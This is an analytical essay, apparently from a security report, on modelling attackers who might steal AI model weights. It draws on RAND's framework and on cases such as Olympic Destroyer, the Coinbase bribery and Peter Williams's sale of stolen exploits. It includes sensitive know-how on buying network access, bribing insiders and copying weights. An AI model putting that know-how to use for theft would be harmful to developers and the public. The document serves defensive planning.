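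A Chinese developer that followed the levels could therefore reach SL4 on paper and still be exposed to the state with the most power over its staff and buildings. American developers may be similarly exposed. RAND's examples of access with an organisation's approval include Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic with court authorisation.

Whether a company should try to resist its own government is partly a political question. Many people would consider a court-approved demand legitimate and a secret raid illegitimate, even if both gave the government the same weights. A profile can record how much power the government has, and the company can decide separately which uses of that power to defend against.

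### A weak state that hosts the weights

RAND's caveat concerns the country where a company is based, but a similar problem arises in any country where the company keeps its weights. Suppose an AI developer rents a data centre in a small host country whose government has a few hackers of ordinary ability. A major cyber power with excellent hackers also wants the weights but has no jurisdiction in the host country or the developer's home country. The table grades the host government and the cyber power from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong).

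| Attribute | Host state | Major cyber power |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | 2 | 5 |
| Budget | 2 | 5 |
| Patience | 3 | 5 |
| Legal reach over the data centre | 5 | 1 |
| Physical reach at the data centre | 5 | 2 |
| Legal reach over headquarters | 1 | 1 |
| Physical reach at headquarters | 1 | 2 |

Neither attacker is stronger on every attribute. The major power has to break in over the internet, recruit someone, or smuggle an agent past the guards. If it breaks in over the internet, a limit on outgoing data may still delay the theft for months. The host government can order the building's operator to admit two officials as "technicians" and tell nobody. The officials could copy a 2-terabyte file to a portable drive in about half an hour, at one gigabyte per second, and carry it out.

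The officials still have to read the weights. If the machines handle them unencrypted, an administrator whom the host can compel may be able to copy them. If the chips keep the weights encrypted even in memory, and only people abroad control the keys, the host needs hardware skills that it may lack. It could try to hire people who have those skills, or offer the major power access to the building in exchange for a share. Without such help, the host could use legal compulsion and force to reach the machines but could not read the weights.

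Suppose the developer deletes the copy in the host country and keeps the weights only at headquarters. The two rows about the data centre no longer matter. The major power is at least as strong as the host on every remaining row and stronger on most, so it dominates. The two attackers were incomparable before the deletion and can now be ranked, although their capabilities are the same.

Countries with more hacking skill probably tend to have more legal reach. The United States and China have many of the best state hackers and also many of the largest data centres and AI companies, so each can compel a great deal at home. A defender who didn't know a target's location could reasonably expect a leading cyber power to have more legal reach than a minor one. But developers know where their machines are, and a leading power's authority over its own companies is of little use against weights stored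 in a small country under another state's influence.

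## Risk tolerance and fear of being identified

A host government that could send two officials into a data centre may still decide not to, because the developer might find out and leave the country. Two attributes describe this kind of restraint. Risk tolerance is how much chance of failure, exposure or punishment an attacker accepts. Attribution sensitivity is how much an attacker loses if somebody identifies it, publicly or privately. A software company with mostly American customers has high attribution sensitivity, because it could lose many of them if it were caught stealing an American model. A government already under heavy sanctions may have little more to lose from being identified.

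### Whether willingness is part of capability

RAND includes an attacker's willingness to use a technique when it scores how feasible that technique is for them. To succeed, the target must have the weakness, and the attacker must be able to exploit it and willing to do so given the cost and risk. RAND asks about willingness "when necessary to steal model weights", so an attacker who prefers quiet methods still counts as willing to use a loud one if nothing else would work.

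The argument for including willingness is that defenders want to know which attacks are likely. A major intelligence service probably employs people who could carry out an armed raid on a data centre in California, but a company that spent its budget preparing for that raid would neglect more likely thefts. Sandia's matrix also includes willingness through its intensity attribute, which covers what attackers will risk.

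The argument against combining ability and willingness in one score is that the score hides why an attacker is unlikely to do something. A foreign intelligence service and a hobbyist might both score low on armed break-in, even though the service has the means and is only unwilling to take the risk. If relations between its country and the target's collapsed, only the service's score should rise, but a reader couldn't predict that from the two scores.

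Counting willingness also fits poorly with RAND's cumulative categories, because an OC4 operation may be less reckless than an OC3 group. A criminal might threaten an engineer's family in a country where a foreign agency would not, for fear of a diplomatic crisis. If willingness counts, a higher-ranked attacker can be less likely to use a given technique. A profile avoids this problem by recording ability and willingness separately and combining them only to predict what an attacker will do.

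### A rule for when to attack

A simple rule for combining them is that an attacker goes ahead if

pV > c + qL

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the weights to the attacker, c is the cost of the operation, q is the chance of being identified, and L is the loss if identified. The left side is the average gain and the right side is the average cost. V, c and L must be in the same units.

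Suppose the weights are worth 100 to each of two invented attackers.

| | Strong agency | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cost (c) | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of being identified (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss if identified (L) | 50 | 5 |
| Average gain (pV) | 20 | 10 |
| Average cost (c + qL) | 30 | 4.5 |
| Expected result | −10 | +5.5 |

The agency is twice as likely to succeed, but only the weaker group attacks. The agency would attack if its loss from identification fell below 30, or if the weights were worth more than 150 to it.

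In this rule, L represents attribution sensitivity, but no term represents risk tolerance, because the rule assumes that attackers care only about their average outcome. One way to include risk tolerance is to multiply qL by a weight r, which is above 1 for a cautious attacker and below 1 for a reckless one. With r below 0.6, the agency would attack despite an expected loss of 50.

All these numbers are the attacker's estimates, which may be wrong. A thief who is sure of staying anonymous sets q at zero and ignores L, however large. People can also disagree about L while agreeing about the attacker's ability, as they did over whether Anthropic's cloud providers would ever steal from it.

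### How investigators identify attackers

The chance of being identified, q, is the chance that somebody notices the attack multiplied by the chance that investigators then work out who did it. If each is 70 percent, q is about 50 percent. Owners of stolen cryptocurrency notice quickly because the money is gone, but copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

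*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, as a gradual process with three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in. Operational analysts combine those findings with other intelligence to work out what kind of organisation was behind the attack. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Each level depends more on judgement than the one before, so investigators can be much less sure which government ordered an attack than which flaw the intruder used.

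Many clues to an attacker's identity come from habits and mistakes. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers whose control servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching office hours in Shanghai. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike linked another hacker to a Chinese army unit partly through an online photo album, which had pictures of the unit's building in a folder named "office".

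Rid and Buchanan warn that an attacker's working hours and language settings are easy to fake. Evidence from outside the hacked computers is probably harder to fake, but few private companies can collect it. When spies broke into networks at the Pentagon and NASA in the late 1990s, American investigators used intercepted communications, human sources, and overhead images showing whether suspected buildings had new communications equipment. They attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

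Rid and Buchanan think attribution depends on how many skilled people are available, how much time they have, and how careful the attacker was. They are fairly optimistic, because even sophisticated attackers make mistakes. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, agrees that states have improved at attribution and says they have attributed much of the significant activity. But that claim covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Outsiders also often can't check an attribution, and Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* points out that governments' claims often rest on intelligence they will not share. The XZ attacker remained publicly unidentified more than two years after Freund found the backdoor, even though anyone could read the code and emails.

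### A false flag at the Winter Olympics

Some attackers plant evidence to make investigators blame somebody else, a tactic known as a false flag. On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer struck the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down display screens and Wi-Fi and took the website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. Within weeks, security companies and news reports had linked it to China, Russia and North Korea.

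Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, concluded that somebody had deliberately copied a Rich header into the malware from a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. A Rich header is a hidden record, often found in Windows programs, of the tools used to build them. The header in one part of the malware perfectly matched Lazarus programs and no other file that Kaspersky knew of. This looked like excellent evidence against North Korea at first, but the header did not fit the code it was supposed to describe. The malware also used the password "123", while Lazarus normally used passwords of at least 30 characters.

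Kaspersky could show that the clue was fake, but not who had planted it. The *Washington Post* had reported within weeks that American officials blamed Russian military spies, but it cited anonymous sources and gave no evidence that others could check. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with this and other attacks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also confirmed that the GRU had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers, as CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records.

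The false flag confused public discussion for weeks but doesn't seem to have fooled American intelligence for long. This is only one case, and the forgery failed. A completely successful forgery wouldn't be counted as a false flag, because everyone would still be blaming the wrong group.

### State hackers after exposure

If the decision rule is roughly right, attackers who lose little from being identified should keep attacking afterwards. North Korea is the clearest example. On 21 February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and five days later the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) named the country. In September 2026 the same group, TraderTraitor, took $387 million from another exchange, Bitget, according to experts cited in AsiaOne's *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts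 say* (2026). In late October it stole more than $6 billion from Binance. Muncaster's *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* (2026) reports that the FBI had blamed the group by 2 November.

North Korea must expect investigators to identify it (q is close to 1), but it steals anyway. New sanctions add little to those it already faces. They may also raise V, the value of a theft to North Korea, since a US State Department spokesman said the country had turned to cybercrime to get around sanctions and pay for weapons.

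Losing part of the money did cost North Korea something. By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That left about $3 billion, roughly twice the Bybit theft. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reported that the hackers were still laundering stolen funds earlier in November. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) puts the thefts in 2026 alone at $7.4 billion. By comparison, an older estimate cited by RAND put the country's investment in cyber operations at $400 million to $800 million.

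Seizing the proceeds reduces V after a theft, but an AI company can't rely on that because nobody can freeze a copied weight file. North Korea's interest in cryptocurrency is weak evidence that it wants weights, but its methods would work against an AI company. TraderTraitor tricks software developers into installing malicious programs during fake job interviews. Other North Koreans secretly take jobs at technology companies, and the FBI says they also steal sensitive data from them.

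GRU Unit 74455 also continued its alleged attacks after the United States charged one of its officers, Anatoliy Kovalev, in 2018 over interference in the 2016 elections. The attacks went on until October 2019, when the unit allegedly targeted websites in Georgia. In 2020, the United States charged Kovalev and five other officers over attacks that also included blackouts in Ukraine and NotPetya, malware that cost three victims alone nearly $1 billion. The officers are unlikely to stand trial because Russia does not extradite its citizens, so their main loss is probably the freedom to travel.

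The GRU seems to prefer anonymity. The unit disguised NotPetya as ransomware, which criminals use to extort money, and *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers* calls the Olympic forgery the unit's second failed false flag. An attacker that did not mind being identified would have less reason to disguise its attacks, although the GRU may also have wanted North Korea to be blamed.

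Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, has a different reason to hide. American agencies believe it breaks into power, water and transport networks so that China could disrupt them in a future conflict, a practice known as pre-positioning. It spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, before the utility learned of it in late 2023. It stayed there even after Microsoft and several Western governments publicly named the group in May 2023. The FBI later removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers, but security researchers afterwards saw signs that the group was rebuilding. China denied involvement.

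Publicity has apparently done Volt Typhoon little harm, but each time the group is discovered it loses a foothold that is useful only if it lasts until a conflict begins. The group mostly uses tools already installed on its victims' machines, which gives defenders less to notice. An attacker like this fears detection more than attribution, and a profile with only one grade for risk tolerance would not show the difference.

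Public exposure can make attackers pause or shut down an operation. After the security firm Mandiant published a report on the Chinese army group APT1 in February 2013, the activity described in the report stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication, according to Rid and Buchanan. Careto, a Spanish-language spying operation, shut down within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. Rid and Buchanan observe that Chinese intrusions are unusually likely to continue after exposure. Even a 41-day pause could give a developer enough time to close the route the attacker was using.

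### Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider

Some young criminals in Britain and the United States take greater risks than state hackers, even though such criminals often go to prison and state hackers who stay in their own countries rarely do. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group of mostly teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft. RAND lists the breach among those at companies that had invested heavily in security. British police arrested one member, Arion Kurtaj, and released him on bail to a hotel. That September, he used a phone, the hotel television and an Amazon streaming stick to break into the games company Rockstar, and he leaked clips of an unfinished game. In December 2023 a judge ordered him detained indefinitely in a secure hospital.

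Kurtaj had a great deal to lose, and the police already knew who he was. In the rule's terms, his L was large and his r was very small. North Korea, by contrast, loses little and may weigh its losses quite carefully. But doctors had judged Kurtaj unfit to stand trial, so a rule about weighing losses against gains may not describe him at all.

Scattered Spider is a similar network of young, mostly English-speaking hackers. In September 2023 it disrupted MGM Resorts' hotels and casinos, reportedly after someone talked the company's IT help desk into giving them access. MGM put the cost at about $100 million. British police arrested a 17-year-old over the attack in July 2024. The arrest did not deter everyone else, and in spring 2025 hackers linked to the network attacked several British retailers. In August 2025 an American judge sentenced another member, Noah Urban, to ten years in prison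 for other thefts.

### Comparing states and criminals

| Attacker | Main aim | Main loss from exposure | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor (North Korea) | Money | Part of the stolen money | Stole more |
| GRU Unit 74455 (Russia) | Disruption | Officers' freedom to travel; some diplomatic cost | Continued attacking |
| Volt Typhoon (China) | Lasting access | Footholds in networks | Tried to rebuild |
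| Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider | Money and fame | Members' liberty | Some members or associates attacked again |

Risk tolerance does not rise or fall steadily with rank in these cases. North Korea and the teenagers are both bold, though their resources are very different. China's and Russia's hackers take different risks, though both have a major state behind them. The person who bears the loss also varies, since a teenager who decides to attack may go to prison, while a general who orders an attack may lose nothing when prosecutors charge a subordinate.

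The cases are a weak test of the rule. Almost any behaviour fits it if we choose V and L after seeing the behaviour, and we can't directly observe either. The cases also include only groups that chose to attack. Agencies that considered an operation and dropped it for fear of exposure leave no public record, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often that fear prevents an attack.

### Whether restraint would survive a crisis

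An attacker can lose its restraint much faster than it can acquire new skills. The strong agency in the example could decide to attack with the same staff, tools and budget. If a military confrontation doubles the value of the weights to the agency, from 100 to 200, its expected result rises from −10 to +10, and it attacks. If instead its rivals have already imposed most of the sanctions they can, its loss from identification might fall from 50 to 20, which raises the expected result to +5.

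Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how this can happen. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite network owned by Viasat, an American company. Western governments formally blamed Russia for the hack in May. By then they had imposed sanctions over the invasion that were far heavier than any likely penalty for the hack.

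Attackers can also become less restrained without a crisis. Rid and Buchanan warned in 2014 that attackers might stop fearing getting caught if those who were caught faced few consequences. RAND notes that its feasibility scores describe the present and that some could change substantially.

A crisis might make some attackers more cautious. A government trying to avoid a war could cancel an operation that its rival might mistake for the start of one. An agency that suddenly becomes willing to attempt a theft still has to gain access, which can take months. But a group that has pre-positioned itself, as Volt Typhoon did, already has access, so its restraint may be the only thing delaying a theft.

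How much weight a defender should give to an attacker's restraint depends on how long the defences take to build. Suppose the weaker group attacks every year, while the agency attacks only in a crisis, which has a 10 percent chance of happening each year. Suppose also that the group has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year and the agency has a 2 percent chance, after accounting for how rarely it attacks. A company choosing a project it can finish this year should start with defences against the group. But if protection against the agency takes three years to build, there is a 27 percent chance that a crisis will begin before it is ready, so the company can't wait for signs of a crisis before starting work.

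A profile should therefore list an attacker's usual risk tolerance and fear of being identified, along with estimates of both in a crisis. The company can use the usual values to guide this year's monitoring and spending, but it should use the crisis values for slow projects, such as redesigning the hardware that holds the weights. If nearly every state would be willing to attack in a crisis, the company will have to compare states for these projects mainly by what they are able to do.

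## Buying missing capabilities

A defender comparing attackers by ability has to consider what they can buy as well as what they already have. An attacker without hackers can hire some, and one without access to a company can bribe an employee. An attribute is convertible if an attacker can buy it or trade it for another attribute. If every attribute were convertible, a defender might need to know only each attacker's budget.

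### The case for ranking attackers by budget

Criminals already specialise and sell to one another. One person breaks into company networks, another writes malicious software, and another launders the money. If attackers can buy what they lack, a profile describes only what they have before they buy. A skilled criminal group that can afford to bribe a contractor has both skill and a login, so it would rank above a contractor who has only the login, although the two looked impossible to rank earlier. Sandia's team accepted part of this argument when they removed funding from their matrix because it could improve the other attributes.

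A simple inequality gives a condition under which money settles the order. Suppose attacker A has a budget of M and grades a₁ to a_d, attacker B has a budget of N and grades b₁ to b_d, and one extra grade of attribute i costs pᵢ. Then A can take every path open to B if

M − N ≥ p₁ × max(0, b₁ − a₁) + … + p_d × max(0, b_d − a_d)

The right side is the cost of raising A to B's grade on every attribute where B leads. After spending that much, A matches B on every attribute and still has at least as much money as B for anything else the path requires.

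The contractor leads the criminal group by three grades of access and one of patience. If a grade of access costs $20,000 and a grade of patience costs $50,000, mostly in wages during the wait, the group outranks the contractor once it has $110,000 more to spend. If nobody sells patience, its price is infinite, so no budget is enough. The inequality also assumes that sellers deliver immediately, sell to anyone, and are never undercover police.

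### Access to company networks

Initial access brokers break into company networks and sell access to others, including ransomware groups. ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026) names several ransomware groups that have bought access instead of breaking in themselves.

Estimates of the average price in 2025 and 2026 differ by a factor of more than 250. The highest comes from the security company Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), which covers five criminal forums. The lowest comes from the crime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ, as reported by The Record. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports one nearly as low.

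| Source | Period | Average asking price |
|---|---|---|
| The Record, citing Darkweb IQ | 2026 | $439 |
| SANS Institute | 2025 | $671 |
| Rapid7, one invitation-only forum | Second half of 2025 | Almost $6,400 |
| Rapid7, all five forums | Second half of 2025 | $113,275 |

Very high prices on a single forum inflated Rapid7's overall average, which had been $2,726 a year earlier across fewer forums. These are also asking prices. If all 530 offers that Rapid7 counted had sold at the average, buyers would have paid about $60 million in six months. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis found only about $14 million in payments to access brokers, according to The Record. It will have missed some payments, but a typical sale is probably for hundreds of dollars or a few thousand.

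About a third of the offers that stated what the account could do were for domain administrator accounts, which control most of the Windows accounts and computers in a network. Darkweb IQ thinks prices fell because there are too many sellers. This market fits the economic argument well, since a criminal who can't break into a network can buy access for less than the price of a laptop.

### Software flaws, spyware and hackers for hire

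Independent researchers and small companies sell zero-days, software flaws unknown to the vendor, to brokers and governments. In 2024 RAND put prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the software. Top prices were still in the millions in February 2026, when the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian broker that had offered million-dollar bounties for flaws in American software, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

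Spyware companies sell a finished service. According to RAND, the Israeli company NSO Group developed a technique that for years let its clients run malicious software on any iPhone. Testimony in a lawsuit by WhatsApp, made public in 2025, put NSO's standard price for European governments between 2018 and 2020 at about $7 million for a system that could target 15 phones at a time. A government with mediocre hackers could have bought first-rate phone hacking for less than the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. A criminal with the same money could not easily have done so, because NSO says it sells only to vetted governments.

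Private clients can hire hackers for jobs such as breaking into an opponent's email during a lawsuit. Prices for single jobs rarely become public. According to American prosecutors, clients paid an Israeli private investigator, Aviram Azari, more than $4.8 million over nearly five years for such campaigns. A judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison in 2023. Rented tools are far cheaper. RAND mentions a phishing service that cost $400 a month and could defeat some two-step logins.

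### How criminals bribed Coinbase's support contractors

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, has used support staff from TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company, since 2017. Some worked in Indore, India, where TaskUs paid $500 to $700 a month, according to a source quoted in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). Their job let them see customers' names, addresses, identity documents and balances.

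Criminals paid some of these agents to copy the records. A lawsuit alleges that one agent began copying them in September 2024, sometimes photographed 200 accounts in a day, and helped recruit colleagues (Weiss 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). The alleged payment was $200 a picture, about a third of a month's wages. TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data, although it laid off 226 people in Indore in January 2025.

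A price of $200 a picture is hard to reconcile with the number of people affected, which was 69,461 according to a notice published by the State of Maine (2025). At one picture each, the criminals would have paid about $14 million. Either they expected to earn a great deal from the data, or they paid much less for most of it.

Coinbase's monitoring had caught agents opening records they did not need, and the company removed those agents. It connected the incidents only after someone emailed on 11 May 2025 demanding money to keep the data private, according to a regulatory filing by Coinbase (2025). Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. Roberts (2025) noted in *Coinbase’s $1.5 billion windfall* that the company had recorded $307 million in expenses from the theft by the end of June. In December,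 Coinbase's chief executive announced that a former agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

A person who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that the culprits belonged to "the Comm", a loose network of teenagers and people in their twenties. Investigators have also linked it to the attack on MGM Resorts. By this account, one team bribed the agents and passed the data to other teams, which posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. Two security researchers found the person credible, but nobody has confirmed the account. If it is true, even the bribery was done by specialists, and the teams split the proceeds.

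The bribes bought only the access the agents already had, which did not include passwords, private keys or customers' funds, so the criminals still had to deceive the customers one at a time. The case is good evidence that criminals can buy access from low-paid workers when many people do the same job, but much weaker evidence that they could buy it from the few people at an AI company who can read the weights.

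### How Peter Williams sold stolen exploits

Peter Williams was much more senior than a support agent. According to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025), he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined a company that became part of L3Harris Trenchant, a US defence contractor that develops exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). He rose to general manager.

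Between about 2022 and 2025, Williams used his access to Trenchant's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts that also provided for later payments for technical support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The broker, Operation Zero, advertises that its customers include the Russian government.

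Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency, and luxuries such as watches and jewellery, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The United States sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, the same day. The Treasury said it had already resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

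The sale price was low. A US attorney said Williams sold the tools for up to $4 million, but the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) puts the amount he received at $1.3 million. The lower figure is about $160,000 a component, and less than 4 percent of the $35 million that Williams admitted his employer had lost. A thief doesn't have to recover the cost of development, so buying stolen tools can cost an attacker far less than building them or buying them honestly.

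This supports the economic argument, because a buyer with no research team obtained the work of one of the best teams. But to get these tools, the broker needed someone who had spent about 15 years earning the trust of intelligence agencies and their suppliers and was willing to betray it.

### Legal authority and earned trust

An attacker can't buy a general power to issue warrants. They can bribe an official to issue one improperly, but the warrant may fail as soon as a court or a superior checks it. The official's authority is also limited to their own jurisdiction.

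A rich attacker can sometimes buy influence over a company. RAND warns that an investor might push a company into a partnership that gives the partner legitimate access to its systems. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought an entire company, the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG, and so gained access to the secrets of dozens of countries over several decades. They needed an owner willing to sell and customers who never found out who the new owners were. A foreign state that tried to buy a leading AI company or its cloud provider would face far more scrutiny.

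Earning trust takes time. The XZ attacker spent two years doing helpful work to gain it. An attacker can avoid the wait by bribing someone who is already trusted, if such a person exists and agrees. RAND also describes intelligence agencies that start early, recruiting people and training them before they apply for sensitive jobs. Many employers look for similar candidates, so an agency can prepare an agent first and choose the target later. A private buyer starting today has no agents already prepared, whatever its budget.

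### Access at one particular laboratory

Access brokers sell entry to whichever networks they have broken into, and buyers of cheap logins usually don't much mind which company they get. Rapid7 found 155 offers for American networks in the second half of 2025. The United States has roughly 20,000 firms with 500 or more employees. Even if every offer was for a different one of these firms, picked at random, a given firm had less than a 1 percent chance of being on sale in that period. Private sales would raise that chance, and a leading AI company's security should lower it.

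Getting into one guarded place can cost far more than the market average. Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme in a facility with no internet connection. RAND cites a report that the people behind it attacked five suppliers and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the building with a USB stick.

Physical access to a lightly guarded place is easier to buy. RAND points out that a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to enter an office or an employee's home at almost no risk to itself. An attacker seeking weights might get a laptop or a password this way, but a burglar would have much more trouble getting into a well-guarded server hall.

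### Sellers who expect to be caught

An employee who sells access risks a career and possibly years in prison. Under the rule for when to attack, a seller who cares only about money will refuse any bribe below qL, where q is the chance of being identified and L is the resulting loss. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year and would lose ten years' pay if identified. At a 30 percent chance of being identified, the bribe has to exceed $3 million, three times the whole budget of an OC3 operation. At 90 percent, it has to exceed $9 million.

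People do not reliably behave this way. Williams risked a senior job and his freedom for $1.3 million, and some insiders leak without being paid. A high expected penalty probably reduces the number of people willing to sell, but it can't guarantee that nobody will.

The buyer takes a risk too, because anyone it approaches may report the approach to the employer. Suppose each person accepts with probability a, reports with probability b, and otherwise ignores the offer. If there are plenty of people to try, the chance that somebody accepts before anybody reports is a/(a + b). This is 83 percent when 10 percent accept and 2 percent report, but about 5 percent when 1 percent accept and 20 percent report. A large support centre may be closer to the first case, and a small team that knows it guards valuable weights may be closer to the second. A bigger bribe raises a but may not change b much,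 while a reward for informers, like Coinbase's, should raise b.

Attackers can get round some of this by lying. RAND notes that a recruiter can claim to represent any organisation, including one whose cause the employee supports, or present the task as harmless, such as a paid trial of a new product. An employee who doesn't realise anything is wrong has no reason to fear punishment or report the approach.

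### What the price of a flaw leaves out

RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. An attacker who spends that much may still be unable to steal an AI company's weights, because the flaw may only give them control of one employee's computer that has no access to the weights. RAND's experts did not count such a flaw as a successful attack unless it brought the attacker closer to the weights.

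The other steps in a theft can cost more than the browser flaw. If the flaw costs $500,000, the other steps cost $1.5 million, and one attempt in ten succeeds, a thief who pays for everything again each time will spend an average of $20 million per success, or 40 times the price of the flaw. The thief may be able to reuse the flaw, but only if nobody noticed it the first time.

Some of those steps may have no market. If a company guards its weights with software that nobody else uses, a researcher has little reason to look for flaws in it without a commission, because a buyer couldn't use them on any other target. The flaws may still be easy to find. RAND considers flaws in widely used software harder to find, since many people search for them, and more valuable, since one flaw opens many targets. The market price of a Chrome flaw could therefore overestimate or underestimate the cost of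 getting past a particular company's own software.

Flaws that attackers buy may also be less useful to them than flaws they find themselves. According to RAND, attackers can generally keep a flaw secret for longer if they discovered it than if they purchased it. This should matter to an attacker who plans to spend a year inside a network.

### Why states pay less

Attackers with equal budgets can differ in ability because, as RAND points out, one more attack costs a state far less than the tools it uses. Suppose an agency has spent $20 million on a set of tools and can use them against another company for $200,000. A newcomer would have to spend most of the $20 million before its first attack. If each has $1 million for the operation, the agency can attack and the newcomer cannot.

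Counting past spending as well improves a ranking of attackers by money, but two agencies that have each spent $1 billion may have bought different things. One may have excellent hackers, while the other may have well-placed agents. Each further attack may also put more than money at risk, because every use of a valuable flaw could expose it and spoil other operations that depend on it.

States can also obtain skill without buying it. RAND reports that Chinese law requires people who discover software flaws to tell the state before they tell the company responsible. RAND therefore expects the Chinese government to know about most flaws reported from China before anyone has fixed them. Criminal groups have no equivalent legal power. The number of flaws matters because RAND thinks monitoring and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker who has two unfixed flaws but not one who has 50. At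 $500,000 each, 50 flaws would cost a private buyer $25 million.

### Which attributes money can replace

The times in this table are rough judgements for a buyer who starts with money and few contacts.

| Attribute | What money can buy | Likely time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | Tools, flaws, freelance hackers, rented AI systems | Days to months | The best sellers choose their customers |
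| Persistence | More attempts | Weeks | Defenders may learn from failures |
| Access to some company | A stolen login | Days | The buyer takes what is on offer |
| Access at one chosen laboratory | A bribed employee | Months to years, if ever | Few people can sell it, and they may report the offer |
| Patience | Wages for a team that waits | As long as the wait | Only somebody already trusted can shorten it |
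| Physical reach | Burglars and hidden devices | Weeks | Well-guarded sites |
| Legal reach | A corrupt official, or a stake in a supplier | Months to years | No general authority |
| Attribution sensitivity | Intermediaries who hide the buyer | Weeks | Intermediaries may talk |

North Korea stole $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025, one and a half times the budget of an OC5 operation. If attackers were ranked by money alone, that would put it at the top of RAND's scale. It could soon hire more hackers and offer larger bribes, but it gained no legal authority over an American data centre and no agents who had already spent years inside an AI company.

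Money therefore removes some differences between attackers but leaves others. If skill and persistence always rise to whatever an attacker's budget allows, only five of the profile's seven attributes matter separately. In the earlier model with a correlation of 0.5, this raises the share of attacker pairs that can be ranked from 25 percent to 33 percent. The economic argument is stronger when the target is an ordinary company with standard software and thousands of staff with similar access, because nearly everything an attacker needs is for sale. It is weakest when the target is a small, closely watched weight store.

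How much capability an attacker can buy also depends on how long the defender's project takes. A company making a change that takes a week can grade attackers by what they have now. If it is planning a three-year hardware redesign, it should assume that any rich attacker will have bought as much hacking skill as sellers will supply, but it has much less reason to raise that attacker's grade for legal reach.

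## AI assistance and the skill of attackers

Attackers can now get much of this hacking skill from an AI agent instead of buying it from people. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Agents can look for weaknesses in a network, write attack code and sort through stolen files. They can't issue a warrant or walk past a guard, so they strengthen some attributes much more than others.

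### How AI changes an attacker's profile

| Attribute | Likely effect of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Hacking skill | Rises, often a great deal |
| Persistence | Rises, because each further attempt costs little |
| Budget | Goes further, because agents replace some paid staff |
| Patience | Waiting costs less but takes just as long |
| Access | Stolen logins become easier to find and use; legitimate access doesn't change |
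| Legal reach | No change |
| Physical reach | Almost no change |
| Risk tolerance | No change, though the risks themselves may change |

The XZ attack illustrates the entry for patience. Much of Jia Tan's work was documentation and translation, which an AI agent could now do cheaply. But Lasse Collin, the project's maintainer, would still have needed to see many months of good work before he trusted a stranger.

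AI can also lead an attacker to strike without reducing the attacker's fear of exposure. The strong agency in the earlier example held back because its expected result was −10. If AI raised its chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3 and cut its costs from 5 to 2, the expected result would be +3, and the agency would attack. AI could either raise or lower an attacker's chance of being identified. A hacker who rents a model leaves records with the company that runs it, but one who uses a stolen account makes the account's owner look responsible.

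### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

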